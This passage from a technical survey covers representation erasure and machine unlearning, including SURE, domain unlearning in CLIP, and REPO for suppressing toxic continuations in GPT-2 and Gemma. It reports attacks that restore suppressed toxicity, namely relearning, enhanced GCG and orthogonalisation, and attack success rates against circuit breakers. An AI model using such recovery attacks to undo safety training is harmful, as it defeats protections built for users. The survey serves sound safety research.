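These erasers take less compute than joint adversarial training and are fairly easy to check. On features from one language model, LEACE took about four seconds and MANCE about eight minutes. The user can stop an iterative eraser at any point, measure both leakage and task accuracy, and release the features only if the balance is acceptable. The newer methods also appear to remove more. When Akbari and colleagues compared erasers on features from BERT fine-tuned for the task, Obliviator reduced prediction of the erased attribute to chance, while the best of the other methods left it 12 to 14 points above chance. The other methods included one that trains BERT itself against an adversary.

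Putting erased features back into a network is harder. A language model's next layer is trained on vectors of a particular size and kind. LEACE and MANCE preserve the number of dimensions, but Obliviator may change it. Simai and colleagues' decoder can return a code to the original size, but small reconstruction errors build up as a model generates text. When they replaced the final features of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with the decoder's output, its perplexity (a measure of how implausible the text is) rose from 3.44 to 2,807. The text stayed fluent when they kept the original features and added only the change in the decoder's output caused by changing the attribute, but this steers the model without erasing anything.

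An eraser also removes the attribute only from the layer where it is applied. Other layers still contain it, and the text model can bring it back. Simai and colleagues edited the final layer because attention in later layers, which draws on the features of other words, partly undid edits made earlier. Belrose and colleagues address this by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They used it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech.

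These methods treat both groups alike, which is a drawback when only one group should change. LEACE moves both groups' averages to the overall average. If the fake reviews from the paid agency make up 1 per cent of the data, the average of the genuine reviews moves by only 1 per cent of the gap between the two averages. But individual genuine reviews can move much further, because the eraser also removes their ordinary variation along the line between those averages. None of the objectives above has a term that holds the genuine reviews in place and moves only the fake ones.

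Erasing an attribute from the features doesn't change the weights that produced them. This is no problem for the hospitals, which share the erased features and keep the X-rays private. But if a company releases a whole network, anyone who has it can skip the eraser and compute the original features. The effect of training on the agency's reviews also remains in the weights, and removing it requires changing the encoder.

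## 2025 and 2026: treating the data to be forgotten as a domain

Machine unlearning changes a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training examples, called the forget set. A company might need this because people have asked it to delete their photographs, or because it has found bad data, such as the agency's reviews. The surest way is to train a new network on only the remaining examples, called the retain set, and other methods are judged by how closely they match this retrained network. Retraining a large network is often too expensive, so most methods modify the existing network to approximate the retrained one in a fraction of the time.

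Training is partly random, so retraining twice gives two different networks. Sepahvand and colleagues therefore define success by comparing distributions. Let μ be the probabilities of outcomes for unlearned networks and ν those for retrained ones. A method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every outcome B,

μ(B) ≤ e^ε · ν(B) + δ and ν(B) ≤ e^ε · μ(B) + δ

If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and 20 per cent of retrained networks misclassify a certain review, then between 17.2 and 23.1 per cent of unlearned networks must misclassify it too.

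The outcomes compared can be losses, features or weights. Two networks can give the same outputs and still differ in their features or weights, so comparing only outputs tends to make unlearning look more successful than it is.

### Measuring the distance from a retrained model

An unlearned model should perform like the retrained model, which may still be accurate on the forget set. If a network has to forget 100 of its 5,000 photographs of dogs, the retrained model learns about dogs from the other 4,900 and still recognises most of the forgotten ones. Sepahvand and colleagues therefore measure the gaps in accuracy between the two models on the forget set, the retain set, the test set and the test images of the affected class.

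They also use membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether the network trained on a given example. These attacks work because networks tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. Suppose a network is very confident about 90 of 100 training reviews and 60 of 100 unseen ones. An attacker who guesses "trained on" for every very confident verdict is correct for 90 of the training reviews and 40 of the unseen ones, or 65 per cent overall. The retrained model was not trained on the forgotten reviews, so it is very confident about 60 of 100 forgotten reviews, the same as for other unseen ones, and the attacker is right half the time.

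A network can also forget too much. If it is confident about only 10 of the 100 forgotten reviews, the attacker reverses the rule, guesses "forgotten" for every low-confidence prediction and is right 75 per cent of the time.

*POUR* (2025) sets out the same standard for cases where the forget set is a whole class. The retrained model has never seen that class, so its accuracy on the class is normally zero.

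### How SURE works

SURE (selective unlearning via representation erasure), the method of Sepahvand and colleagues, adds an adversary to the finished network and trains it as in a DANN. The two domains are the forget set and a validation set of examples that the network has never trained on. The adversary is a small network with two layers and random starting weights. Each training step has three parts:

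1. Pass retain examples through the encoder and the task classifier, and compute the task loss.
2. Pass forget and validation examples through the encoder, a gradient reversal layer and the adversary, and compute the adversary's loss in telling the two sets apart.
3. Update all the weights with one backward pass on the sum of the two losses.

The two objectives are

task: average of Ltask over the retain set

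adversary: λ · (average of Ldom over the forget set + average of Ldom over the validation set)

The reversed gradient pushes the encoder to make the forget and validation examples alike.

Neither objective uses the class labels of the forget set, so SURE does not need them, whereas gradient ascent on the forget set does. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point and can easily make the network forget too much. SURE's updates should shrink once the forget examples look like unseen ones, although gradient reversal can overshoot that point, as it did with the one-number network.

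*Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning* (2024) had already trained a network against a membership attacker for this purpose. The network learns to defeat the attack while keeping its general performance.

### Why the comparison set is unseen data

The forget examples are made to resemble validation examples rather than the retain set because the network has trained on both the forget and retain sets. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, its features already have the same distribution as those of the retain set. An adversary trying to tell these two sets apart could do no better than guess from the start, so it would give the encoder no useful training signal. Forget and validation examples differ only because the network trained on one set and not the other, and unlearning has to remove that difference.

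This argument requires the validation set to have the same distribution as the forget set, as it did in Sepahvand and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the company compares the agency's fake reviews with unseen genuine ones. The adversary can then use both the traces of training and the agency's writing style to tell them apart, and the encoder will learn to hide both. A retrained model would have no traces of the fake reviews, but it might still represent their style, because it represents the style of any text it reads. To imitate the retrained model, the company would need unseen fake reviews by the same agency. If it instead wants the network to treat fake reviews as genuine, unseen genuine reviews are the right comparison set, but this is a different goal from unlearning.

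Forgetting a whole class raises a similar problem. Sepahvand and colleagues say only that the validation set shares the forget set's distribution, and they name no other comparison set for whole classes in the main text or the appendices. Taken literally, this means that when the network has to forget dogs, the adversary compares training images of dogs with unseen images of dogs. An encoder can make these two sets match perfectly and still recognise every dog, because the match hides only which dogs were in the training data.

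The class probably disappears because the retain set no longer contains any dogs, and the task loss therefore constantly rewards the classifier for giving "dog" a lower probability.

SURE also lets the features of both the validation and retain sets change. The reversed gradient acts on the validation examples too, so the encoder could make the sets match by encoding unseen images as if it had memorised them. ADDA prevented the equivalent problem by freezing its source encoder. On the retain set, the task loss preserves the network's predictions but allows its features to change as long as those predictions stay correct. SURE also needs access to the retain set, which *POUR* describes as often unavailable for privacy or practical reasons.

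### Results on CIFAR-10

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a common image network. Sepahvand and colleagues trained one original network and tested each method on five forget sets. Each forget set was a random sample from all classes, part of one class, or a whole class.

They compared SURE with eight other methods. The strongest were L1Sparse and SCRUB. L1Sparse continues training on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. A third method gives the forget examples random labels. The table shows the gaps from the retrained model, in percentage points, for forget sets of 100 images from one class.

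| Accuracy gap | SURE | L1Sparse | SCRUB | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, best epoch | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Forget set, five best epochs | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Retain set, best epoch | 0.46 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 7.82 |
| Retain set, five best epochs | 0.42 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 6.37 |
| Test set, best epoch | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| Test set, five best epochs | 0.66 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
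| Same class in test set, best epoch | 0.84 | 2.04 | 1.68 | 2.34 |
| Same class in test set, five best epochs | 2.41 | 2.53 | 2.24 | 3.34 |

SURE was closest to the retrained model on the forget set. But each image in that set counts for one point, and SCRUB's gap varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. L1Sparse preserved the retain set best at its best epoch, but not on average over its five best. The five-epoch averages are probably the better guide for users, who would have trouble finding the best epoch without a retrained model to compare with.

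The method also worked with outliers. In one experiment, 50 of the 1,000 forget images were completely scrambled, and the original network had memorised them along with the rest. SURE had the smallest gap on every measure of accuracy.

In another experiment, unrelated to privacy, Sepahvand and colleagues swapped the labels of some images in two classes, trained a network on them, and then tried to make it forget the swapped examples. If this works, the network should classify those images correctly. After SURE, the network still misclassified 12.25 per cent of them, the same as after L1Sparse, compared with 10.5 per cent after SCRUB. Continuing to train on the retain set alone, which is roughly SURE without its adversary, left 29.75 per cent misclassified. The adversary therefore seems to reduce errors considerably, but methods that need less computation did at least as well here.

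The results were also close on a larger network, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. When it had to forget part of a class, SURE did better than L1Sparse on four measures and worse on three. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection of images, SURE did better than L1Sparse and SCRUB on nearly every measure except running time.

### Reading membership from the features

When the forget set was random, the ordinary membership attacks had about the same success against every method, including the retrained model, so passing them doesn't show that a method has forgotten the data. The attacks were more informative when the forget examples all belonged to one class, and in that setting SURE came closest to the retrained model.

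Sepahvand and colleagues then gave the attacker the features instead of the outputs. Their attacker is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies an example using the labels of the examples with the most similar features. In one version, it is trained to distinguish forget examples from test examples. In the other, it is trained to distinguish training examples from test examples and then applied to the forget set. SURE's results were the closest to the retrained model's in both versions.

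This is a probe as the earlier sections use the term, and it is a reasonable one because it differs in kind from the adversary used in training. But the forget sets in this test had only ten images each, and the experiment used only one kind of probe. Another kind might still find traces, as happened with the maximum-entropy method.

Sepahvand and colleagues also tested stability by tuning every method for forget sets of 500 images and reusing the same settings for sets of 100 and 10. L1Sparse and SCRUB were comparable to SURE at 500 images but fell further behind as the forget set shrank. Deletion requests vary in size, so a method that needs retuning for each one is less practical.

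SURE's main drawback is its running time, because it needs more updates than the other methods, especially when the forget examples come from every class. Sepahvand and colleagues suggest giving the adversary each example's class, so that it compares forgotten dogs, for instance, only with unseen dogs. This would require training and storing several adversaries.

### Pulling domains apart to suppress one of them

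SURE hides the difference between two sets of examples, but exposing that difference helps when a network should treat the sets differently. Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025) introduce such a task in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. In approximate domain unlearning, a network should fail to recognise objects in one visual style, or domain, such as sketches, while still recognising the same objects in other styles, such as photographs. For example, a self-driving car should recognise real cars but not the drawings of cars on roadside advertisements.

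They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The obvious approach is to train it to classify the retained domains correctly and to give every class the same probability for images from the forgotten domain, but this alone worked poorly in collections with four styles. CLIP gives a drawn car and a photographed car similar features, so lowering its accuracy on one tends to lower it on the other.

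Kawamura and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the domains apart:

30 · (domain classifier's loss) − 10 · MMD²

The encoder and the domain classifier both minimise this term. No layer reverses the gradient, so the encoder learns to help the classifier instead of hindering it. The minus sign in front of the MMD has the same effect, because the encoder increases the distance that earlier methods reduced. A second addition generates extra inputs for the encoder from each image, since some drawings look much more like photographs than others.

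The table gives accuracies averaged over every choice of one domain to forget. "Without separation" is the obvious approach described above.

| Collection | Forgotten domain, without separation | Forgotten domain, full method | Retained domains, without separation | Retained domains, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs and sketches | 3.6% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 64.1% |
| Office-Home | 60.1% | 35.7% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
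| Mini DomainNet | 50.6% | 26.9% | 85.2% | 78.3% |

The full method made a large difference where the obvious approach had failed. However, it lowered accuracy on the retained domains of Mini DomainNet by almost seven points, and the network still recognised more than a quarter of the images it was supposed to forget. Neither addition was enough alone on Office-Home, where accuracy on the forgotten domain was 48.3 per cent with only the separation term, 56.0 per cent with only the extra inputs, and 35.7 per cent with both.

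A classifier could name the domain of an Office-Home image from its features 26 per cent of the time before training and 79 per cent after. The 26 per cent is hardly better than guessing among four domains, which is surprisingly low for a model as capable as CLIP, so it may reflect a poorly trained classifier more than a lack of information. Either way, the method makes the domain easier to identify. That would be a failure if the aim were to hide where an image came from, but a network that has to treat drawings and photographs differently must be able to tell them apart.

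### When training covers only some of the classes

Kawamura and colleagues tested their method on the same kinds of object they had used to train it. A self-driving car will meet drawings of things that nobody included in the training. Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, therefore trained on a fraction of the classes and tested on all of them. They compared the earlier method with gradient ascent restricted to selected weights, and with a new method that scatters the unwanted features. These are the accuracies on DomainNet, with one domain to forget:

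| Classes used in training | Method | Forgotten domain | Retained domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Kawamura and colleagues | 14.6% | 24.5% |
| 25% | Selected weights | 55.6% | 77.7% |
| 25% | Scattering | 34.0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | Kawamura and colleagues | 19.7% | 49.3% |
| 50% | Selected weights | 28.0% | 77.1% |
| 50% | Scattering | 20.1% | 75.4% |
| 100% | Kawamura and colleagues | 27.9% | 81.5% |
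| 100% | Selected weights | 18.0% | 77.8% |
| 100% | Scattering | 14.4% | 76.8% |

When trained on only a quarter of the classes, the earlier method suppressed performance on the forgotten domain but also ruined it on the retained ones. Udupa and colleagues attribute this to the MMD, which pushes the domains apart along the line between their averages. The direction of that line depends on the classes in the training data. If those are mostly vehicles, the network learns how drawings of vehicles differ from photographs of them, and applying the same shift to a photograph of a dog may move it away from other dogs. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the methods also differ in which parts of the network they train.

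Scattering first selects the weights that matter mainly to the forgotten domain. For each weight, let Ff and Fr be the average squared gradient of the loss on the forgotten and retained domains. The method changes the weight only if

(Ff − Fr) / (Ff + Fr) > 0.3

A weight with Ff = 3 and Fr = 1 scores 0.5 and may change, while one with Ff = 1.5 and Fr = 1 scores 0.2 and stays fixed. The restricted version of gradient ascent uses the same rule.

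For each image from the forgotten domain, the method then finds the retained image of a different class with the most similar features and moves their features closer together. A drawn car might end up among photographs of buses. The comparison set therefore consists of retained images with the wrong label, which makes sense because the network should fail on drawings. A second term keeps photographs of cars closer to each other than to drawn cars.

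Using scattering to make the model forget paintings lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 63.4 to 49.3 per cent. This loss is considerable, though much smaller than with the earlier method, which lowered accuracy to 28.5 per cent. The result doesn't support Udupa and colleagues' claim that selecting weights "mathematically guarantees" the preservation of what the model knows about other classes. The accuracies in the table also combine classes used in training with classes that were not, so they don't show how well the forgetting carried over to the unused classes.

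### Classes that exist only in the source

Domain adaptation can carry unwanted knowledge into the new domain. For example, the owner of a land-use classifier trained in one country may not want it to recognise airports and military sites after it is adapted to another. Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't*, found that adaptation transfers the ability to recognise such classes even when the target data contain no examples of them. After ordinary adaptation on the Office collection, a network recognised 90.1 per cent of the target images from three classes that had appeared only in the source data.

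They assume that the source data are no longer available, so there is no forget set to give to an adversary. Their method generates one. It adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the network is confident that the image shows, for example, an airport. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Train the network to adapt to the target domain and to give the artificial image a new label without "airport".
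2. Adjust the image again so that the changed network once more takes it for an airport.

The opponent is therefore a changing set of images, whereas SURE's opponent is a classifier that takes features as input. To make the new label, the method sets the probability of the unwanted class to 0 and scales up the others. If the unwanted class is airport and the network gives 0.7 to airport, 0.2 to residential area and 0.1 to grassland, the label becomes 0, 0.67 and 0.33. This changes the network's other predictions as little as possible. Giving every class the same probability instead lowered accuracy on the retained classes of Office-Home from 75.1 to 70.5 per cent, and random labels lowered it to 1.5 per cent.

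The timing of the unlearning mattered just as much. When Devalapally and colleagues ran it before adaptation, the network still recognised 52 per cent of the images from the unwanted classes. When they ran it after adaptation, accuracy on the retained classes fell to 58.2 per cent. Doing both at once reduced accuracy on the unwanted classes to zero on all three standard collections and kept accuracy on the retained classes within about a percentage point of the retrained model's.

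On DomainNet, a membership attack succeeded 53.1 per cent of the time against the retrained model and 42.2 per cent against the new method. Devalapally and colleagues count the lower figure as better, but if the aim is to behave like the retrained model, five of the eight simpler methods they tested did better, with success rates closer to 53.1 per cent. Their attack also used only the network's outputs, although they warn that sensitive information may remain in internal features when the outputs no longer show it.

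### Forgetting that spreads

All of these methods have to stop the forgetting from spreading to inputs that the network should treat as before. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) measured how far it spreads. They trained a network on 26 kinds of object in four styles and made it forget one kind in one style, such as sketches of tigers. Photographs, paintings and clip art of tigers stayed in the retain set.

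The table shows how often three networks misclassified tigers, and their accuracy on the retain set, which was 96.0 per cent before unlearning.

| Network | Errors on sketched tigers | Errors on other tigers | Accuracy on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 19.9% | 3.3% | 96.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 96.1% | 83.7% | 76.7% |

Gradient ascent on the sketches alone erased tigers in every style. Ahmed and colleagues' method did much the same, but it contains a term that deliberately spreads the forgetting to similar images, so its figures are not evidence of accidental spillover. When they removed that term, accuracy on the retain set was still only 82.8 per cent, even though another term in the loss was meant to keep the network's scores for retained images close to their original values.

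Forgetting a class did the most damage to the class most similar to it. Forgetting tigers lowered accuracy on lions by 75 per cent, and forgetting scissors lowered it on pliers by 46 per cent. But forgetting lions lowered accuracy on tigers by only 9 per cent, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. The effect depended partly on how much of the encoder could change. With the encoder frozen, the network kept 92.1 per cent accuracy on the retain set but forgot only 60.6 per cent of the sketched tigers.

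In the first row of the table, a model that has never seen a sketch of a tiger still recognises four out of five sketched tigers, because it knows tigers from photographs and paintings. A network that fails on all of them is therefore not in the state it would have reached without the sketches. Suppressing a domain is a different goal from unlearning a set of examples, and a method that achieves one will usually fail at the other.

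### What remains in the features

A network can match the retrained model's predictions exactly and still have different features. For example, the task classifier may ignore some directions in the features, so information stored there doesn't affect its predictions. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) criticises the usual evaluations for looking mainly at outputs and at small datasets such as CIFAR-10, and instead compares the features of unlearned and retrained models on ImageNet.

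In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) examined this for networks made to forget one class of CIFAR-10. They trained ten models without that class to see how much retrained models differ from one another, and an eleventh as a check. To compare two networks, they calculated the similarity between each network's representations of every pair of images, then used centred kernel alignment to measure how well the two sets of similarities agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

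They also tested how easily each network could relearn the forgotten class. They trained it on five images of that class and counted the epochs until it recognised 90 per cent of the class's test images.

| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class | Similarity to retrained models | Epochs to relearn | Accuracy on other classes after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | – | – |
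| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 4–5 | 0% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | never | – |

SSD and Amnesiac are two other methods that researchers usually judge by their outputs, and POUR-D is a version of *POUR*, which works on the features. By accuracy alone, all four methods had forgotten the class. But their features were all less similar to the retrained models' features than the retrained models' features were to each other, and SCRUB's were even less similar to them than the original network's were.

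Models treated with SSD and POUR-D also relearned the class much faster than the retrained models did, and with less damage to the other classes, which suggests that some knowledge of the class had survived. The numbers of runs were small, though, with three for each unlearning method and ten for the retrained models. One POUR-D run and three of the retrained models never reached the threshold.

A network can differ from the retrained model without retaining information about the forgotten class. Of the four methods, Amnesiac produced features least similar to the retrained model's, but its networks never relearned the class in the time allowed. SCRUB's networks relearned it fastest, but only by losing every other class, perhaps because they had begun to give all images the same label. Relearning is a more direct test than similarity of whether the forgotten class can be recovered.

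Yong and colleagues also found that unlearning differed most clearly from retraining in the retained classes. Retraining without a class also shifts the features of the remaining classes. Three of the unlearning methods, including SCRUB and SSD, shifted those features on average roughly at right angles to the direction of retraining, and slightly away from it. SCRUB and SSD still kept their accuracy on the retained classes above 97 per cent, so high accuracy on the retain set is weak evidence that the network processes those inputs as a retrained model would.

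They did not test SURE. Its adversary compares forgotten and unseen examples within a single network, so its objective does not require the features to resemble those of a retrained model. Sepahvand and colleagues did find that, after matching corresponding neurons, SURE brought the weights of the second-to-last layer closer to the retrained model's than every other method except L1Sparse. They did not test how quickly the network could relearn what it had forgotten.

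## 2026: erasing toxic continuations from language models

A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Web pages contain a lot of abuse, so models trained on them sometimes continue a harmless prompt with abusive text. In 2026 Sepahvand and colleagues adapted SURE, their method for forgetting images, to this problem and called the result *REPO* (representation erasure-based preference optimization). REPO's adversary learns to distinguish toxic text from benign text, instead of forgotten images from unseen ones as in SURE.

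Nobody could remove every abusive sentence from a web-sized training set, so there is no model retrained without them to imitate. The aim is therefore to suppress toxic continuations rather than to unlearn them in the strict sense.

### Two continuations of each prompt

The training data come from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of how safety training reduces toxicity, and consist of 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. Each prompt has a benign continuation, made by always choosing the model's most likely next token, and a toxic one, made by using a toxicity classifier to steer the model towards abuse. The toxic continuations are the forget set, and the benign ones are both the retain set and the comparison set.

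Both continuations follow the same prompt, so the adversary cannot identify the toxic one from the prompt's topic. It might still do so from how the text was generated. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, so the adversary could learn to detect repetition, and the encoder would then remove information about repetition as well as toxicity.

The adversary receives the features of one token at a time from the language model's last block and predicts which kind of continuation the token belongs to. It has two layers with 16 hidden units, or about 12,000 weights for GPT-2 Small, compared with 124 million in the language model. Since the language model processes text from left to right, the prompt's tokens have the same features whichever continuation follows, so the adversary can only use the continuation's tokens to distinguish the two kinds.

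To defeat it, the model must give an insult features like those of ordinary words. This changes what the model writes next, because the last block's features h are all that the output layer receives. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the output layer computes

p(next token) = softmax(Wh)

where W is a matrix of weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the toxic and benign features have the same distribution, the predictions made from them must have the same distribution too. After one insult, the model then predicts the kind of word that follows in benign text, and a second insult becomes unlikely. In GPT-2 Small, REPO raised the perplexity of the toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8, so the model now considers them much less probable.

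The adversary compares the two sets as wholes, so a toxic continuation about football could end up with the features of a benign one about cookery without any penalty.

### The objective

Let Ladv be the adversary's cross-entropy, averaged over the tokens of both continuations. Let LKL be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the new one, measured on the benign text. The adversary minimises Ladv, while the language model minimises

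α · LKL − (1 − α) · Ladv

A gradient reversal layer supplies the minus sign. Dividing by α rescales the objective without changing its minimum, and gives

LKL − λ · Ladv, with λ = (1 − α)/α

Sepahvand and colleagues used α = 0.5 for Gemma-2B, so λ was 1, and α = 0.2 for the GPT-2 models, so λ was 4. (Their list of settings describes α as the weight of the adversary, which would make λ only ¼ for GPT-2. The training algorithm puts α on the KL term, as above.)

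Without the KL term, matching could worsen the model's predictions on benign text. Suppose the original model gives abusive next tokens a total probability of 1 per cent within benign text and 20 per cent within toxic text. The adversary could fail just as badly if both figures became 1 per cent, 10 per cent or 20 per cent, or if the model produced the same nonsense after every text. Only LKL favours the first outcome, because it is zero only if the predictions on benign text are unchanged.

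The KL term constrains the network more tightly than SURE's task loss does, because it compares the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. SURE's task loss rewards the network only for giving the correct label a high probability.

### Results on GPT-2 Small

Sepahvand and colleagues used the 1,199 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to elicit abuse. An automated classifier, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the model's continuations from 0 to 1. The researchers used perplexity on Wikipedia text to measure the damage to the model's handling of ordinary language.

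| Training | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, paired data | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.512 | 0.282 | 28.0 |
| Benign text only | 0.445 | 0.237 | 45.8 |
| SURE-style objective | 0.375 | 0.202 | 34.0 |
| REPO | 0.191 | 0.102 | 28.2 |

REPO removed 63 per cent of the measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and barely changed the perplexity. Ordinary training on the benign continuations was surprisingly harmful, probably because they contain only the model's own most likely tokens. Training on such text makes a model overconfident, so it does badly on sentences written by people. The KL term avoids this by training the model to reproduce the original probabilities, including those of the less likely tokens.

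The SURE-style objective was better than benign text alone on both measures, so an adversary helps even with a poor anchor. Sepahvand and colleagues attribute REPO's further gain to combining the KL term with the token-level adversary, but the table does not show how much each contributed.

They also replaced the two-layer adversary with a linear one. Training with the linear adversary reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to 0.240, which achieved 85 per cent of the two-layer adversary's reduction with almost the same perplexity, so the hidden layer contributes only a small part of the effect.

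In another test, they averaged the features over short segments before passing them to the adversary. The changes to the features, which had been concentrated on the toxic words when single tokens were used, spread to the neighbouring words, and the balance between toxicity and fluency got worse. This is expected, because the gradient of an average passes equally to every token in the segment, so the harmless words around an insult get the same push as the insult.

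### Larger models and recovery tests

Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with four other methods on GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and negative preference optimization (NPO) change the probabilities of whole continuations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and circuit breakers change the features, but use no adversary. After training, the researchers applied several recovery tests, which try to bring the toxic behaviour back. These are the toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts:

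| Model and test | REPO | DPO | NPO | RMU | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (originally 0.513), after training | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.363 | 0.332 |
| Relearning, toxic text | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| Relearning, benign text | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.314 |
| Enhanced GCG | 0.208 | 0.660 | 0.347 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Orthogonalisation | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.525 | 0.335 |
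| Gemma-2B (originally 0.486), after training | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.439 | 0.356 | 0.412 |
| Relearning, toxic text | 0.257 | 0.304 | 0.461 | 0.579 | 0.402 |
| Relearning, benign text | 0.216 | 0.304 | 0.453 | 0.344 | 0.421 |
| Enhanced GCG | 0.217 | 0.269 | 0.472 | 0.358 | 0.428 |
| Orthogonalisation | 0.217 | 0.248 | 0.442 | 0.357 | 0.415 |

REPO has the lowest score in every row. Its lead over DPO is only two or three hundredths before the recovery tests, so its main advantage is that less toxicity comes back during them. This is clearest with enhanced GCG on GPT-2 Medium, where REPO's score barely changed and DPO's rose above the original model's. Orthogonalisation is the exception, since on GPT-2 Medium it raised REPO's score by 0.102 and DPO's by 0.091, leaving the two nearly level.

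NPO seems to have been poorly tuned for Gemma-2B. On the paired data, it raised the model's toxicity from 0.208 to 0.247, whereas REPO lowered it to 0.083. Comparing REPO with a baseline that made the model more toxic provides little evidence about the merits of either method.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 0.25, Gemma-2B scored 0.418 originally and 0.422 after REPO. The other methods scored between 0.411 and 0.423, so none of them noticeably lowered the score. But a model trained to give insults the features of ordinary words may become worse at judging whether a message is abusive, and MMLU and perplexity would probably not reveal this.

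### Changing the probabilities instead: DPO and NPO

DPO trains on the same kind of pairs. Write rb for the benign continuation's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and rt for the same ratio for the toxic continuation. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, set out, DPO minimises

−(1/β) · log σ(β log rb − β log rt)

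where σ is the sigmoid function and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Only the difference between the logarithms matters. If the new model halves the probability of the benign continuation and quarters that of the toxic one, the loss falls, although the benign text has become less likely. DPO thus has a weaker anchor for benign text than REPO.

NPO drops the benign continuation and minimises

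(2/β) · log(1 + rt^β)

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2rt^β/(1 + rt^β). With β = 0.5, this factor falls from 1 at the start to 0.18 once the toxic text is a hundred times less likely. Plain gradient ascent does not scale down its updates in this way, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the rapid collapse of models trained with it.

Both losses depend on a continuation only through its total probability. The model can lower that probability by changing a few predictions at the start and leaving the rest alone. REPO's adversary examines every token separately, so it would still detect the later tokens.

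DPO makes changes throughout the network. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) examined four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that neurons associated with toxicity accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of its effect. The rest came from shifts across all the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the example that Sepahvand and colleagues plotted, DPO and NPO likewise made small changes at many tokens, while REPO made large changes at the toxic words, mostly in the later layers. REPO's changes are concentrated in those layers partly because its adversary is placed there.

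The weights that can produce abuse are still there after REPO training, although *REPO* describes its edits as deep. Each feed-forward neuron has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the features when active. Sepahvand and colleagues took the 2,000 neurons most aligned with toxicity and compared their vectors before and after training. The vectors' directions hardly changed, although the neurons' activations changed more than under DPO or NPO. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* found that DPO also leaves the toxic vectors largely in place, and that the model bypasses them. REPO seems to make the model bypass them more thoroughly.

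*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) deletes a toxic subspace directly from the feed-forward weights. It argues that deleting individual toxic vectors is not enough, because combinations of other vectors can reconstruct them.

### Moving features without an adversary: RMU and circuit breakers

RMU picks a random direction u and a length c, and trains the model to minimise

‖h − c · u‖²

on the forget set, while keeping the features of the retain set close to their original values. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, show that this loss has two parts. One moves the average of the forgotten features to the target, and the other shrinks the spread around that average until all the features sit at a single point.

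Collapsing the features in this way removes the differences between toxic texts, but it makes toxicity easier to detect, because an adversary could recognise toxic text by the position of its features. No real text has features at the random target, so the later layers have never learned to process them. On GPT-2 Small, the perplexity of the toxic continuations rose to 2,080, and the model answered toxic prompts with largely unintelligible text. With REPO the perplexity was 70.8, because REPO moves the features to a region that real sentences occupy.

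Circuit breakers tell the features what to leave and not where to go. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, minimise

max(0, cosine similarity of h and h₀)

where h₀ is the original feature vector for the same harmful text. If h₀ is (3, 4), the loss is zero at (4, −3), where the vectors are at right angles, and also at (−3, −4), where they point in opposite directions. A separate term again holds the retained features in place.

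In tests by Sepahvand and colleagues, circuit breakers did well on the paired data, lowering GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 0.281 to 0.120, but did not generalise well to RealToxicityPrompts. This criticism is fair for this task, but the method was designed for a different one. Zou and colleagues applied it to chat models that already refused harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the average success rate of a range of attacks from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, with almost no loss of conversational quality.

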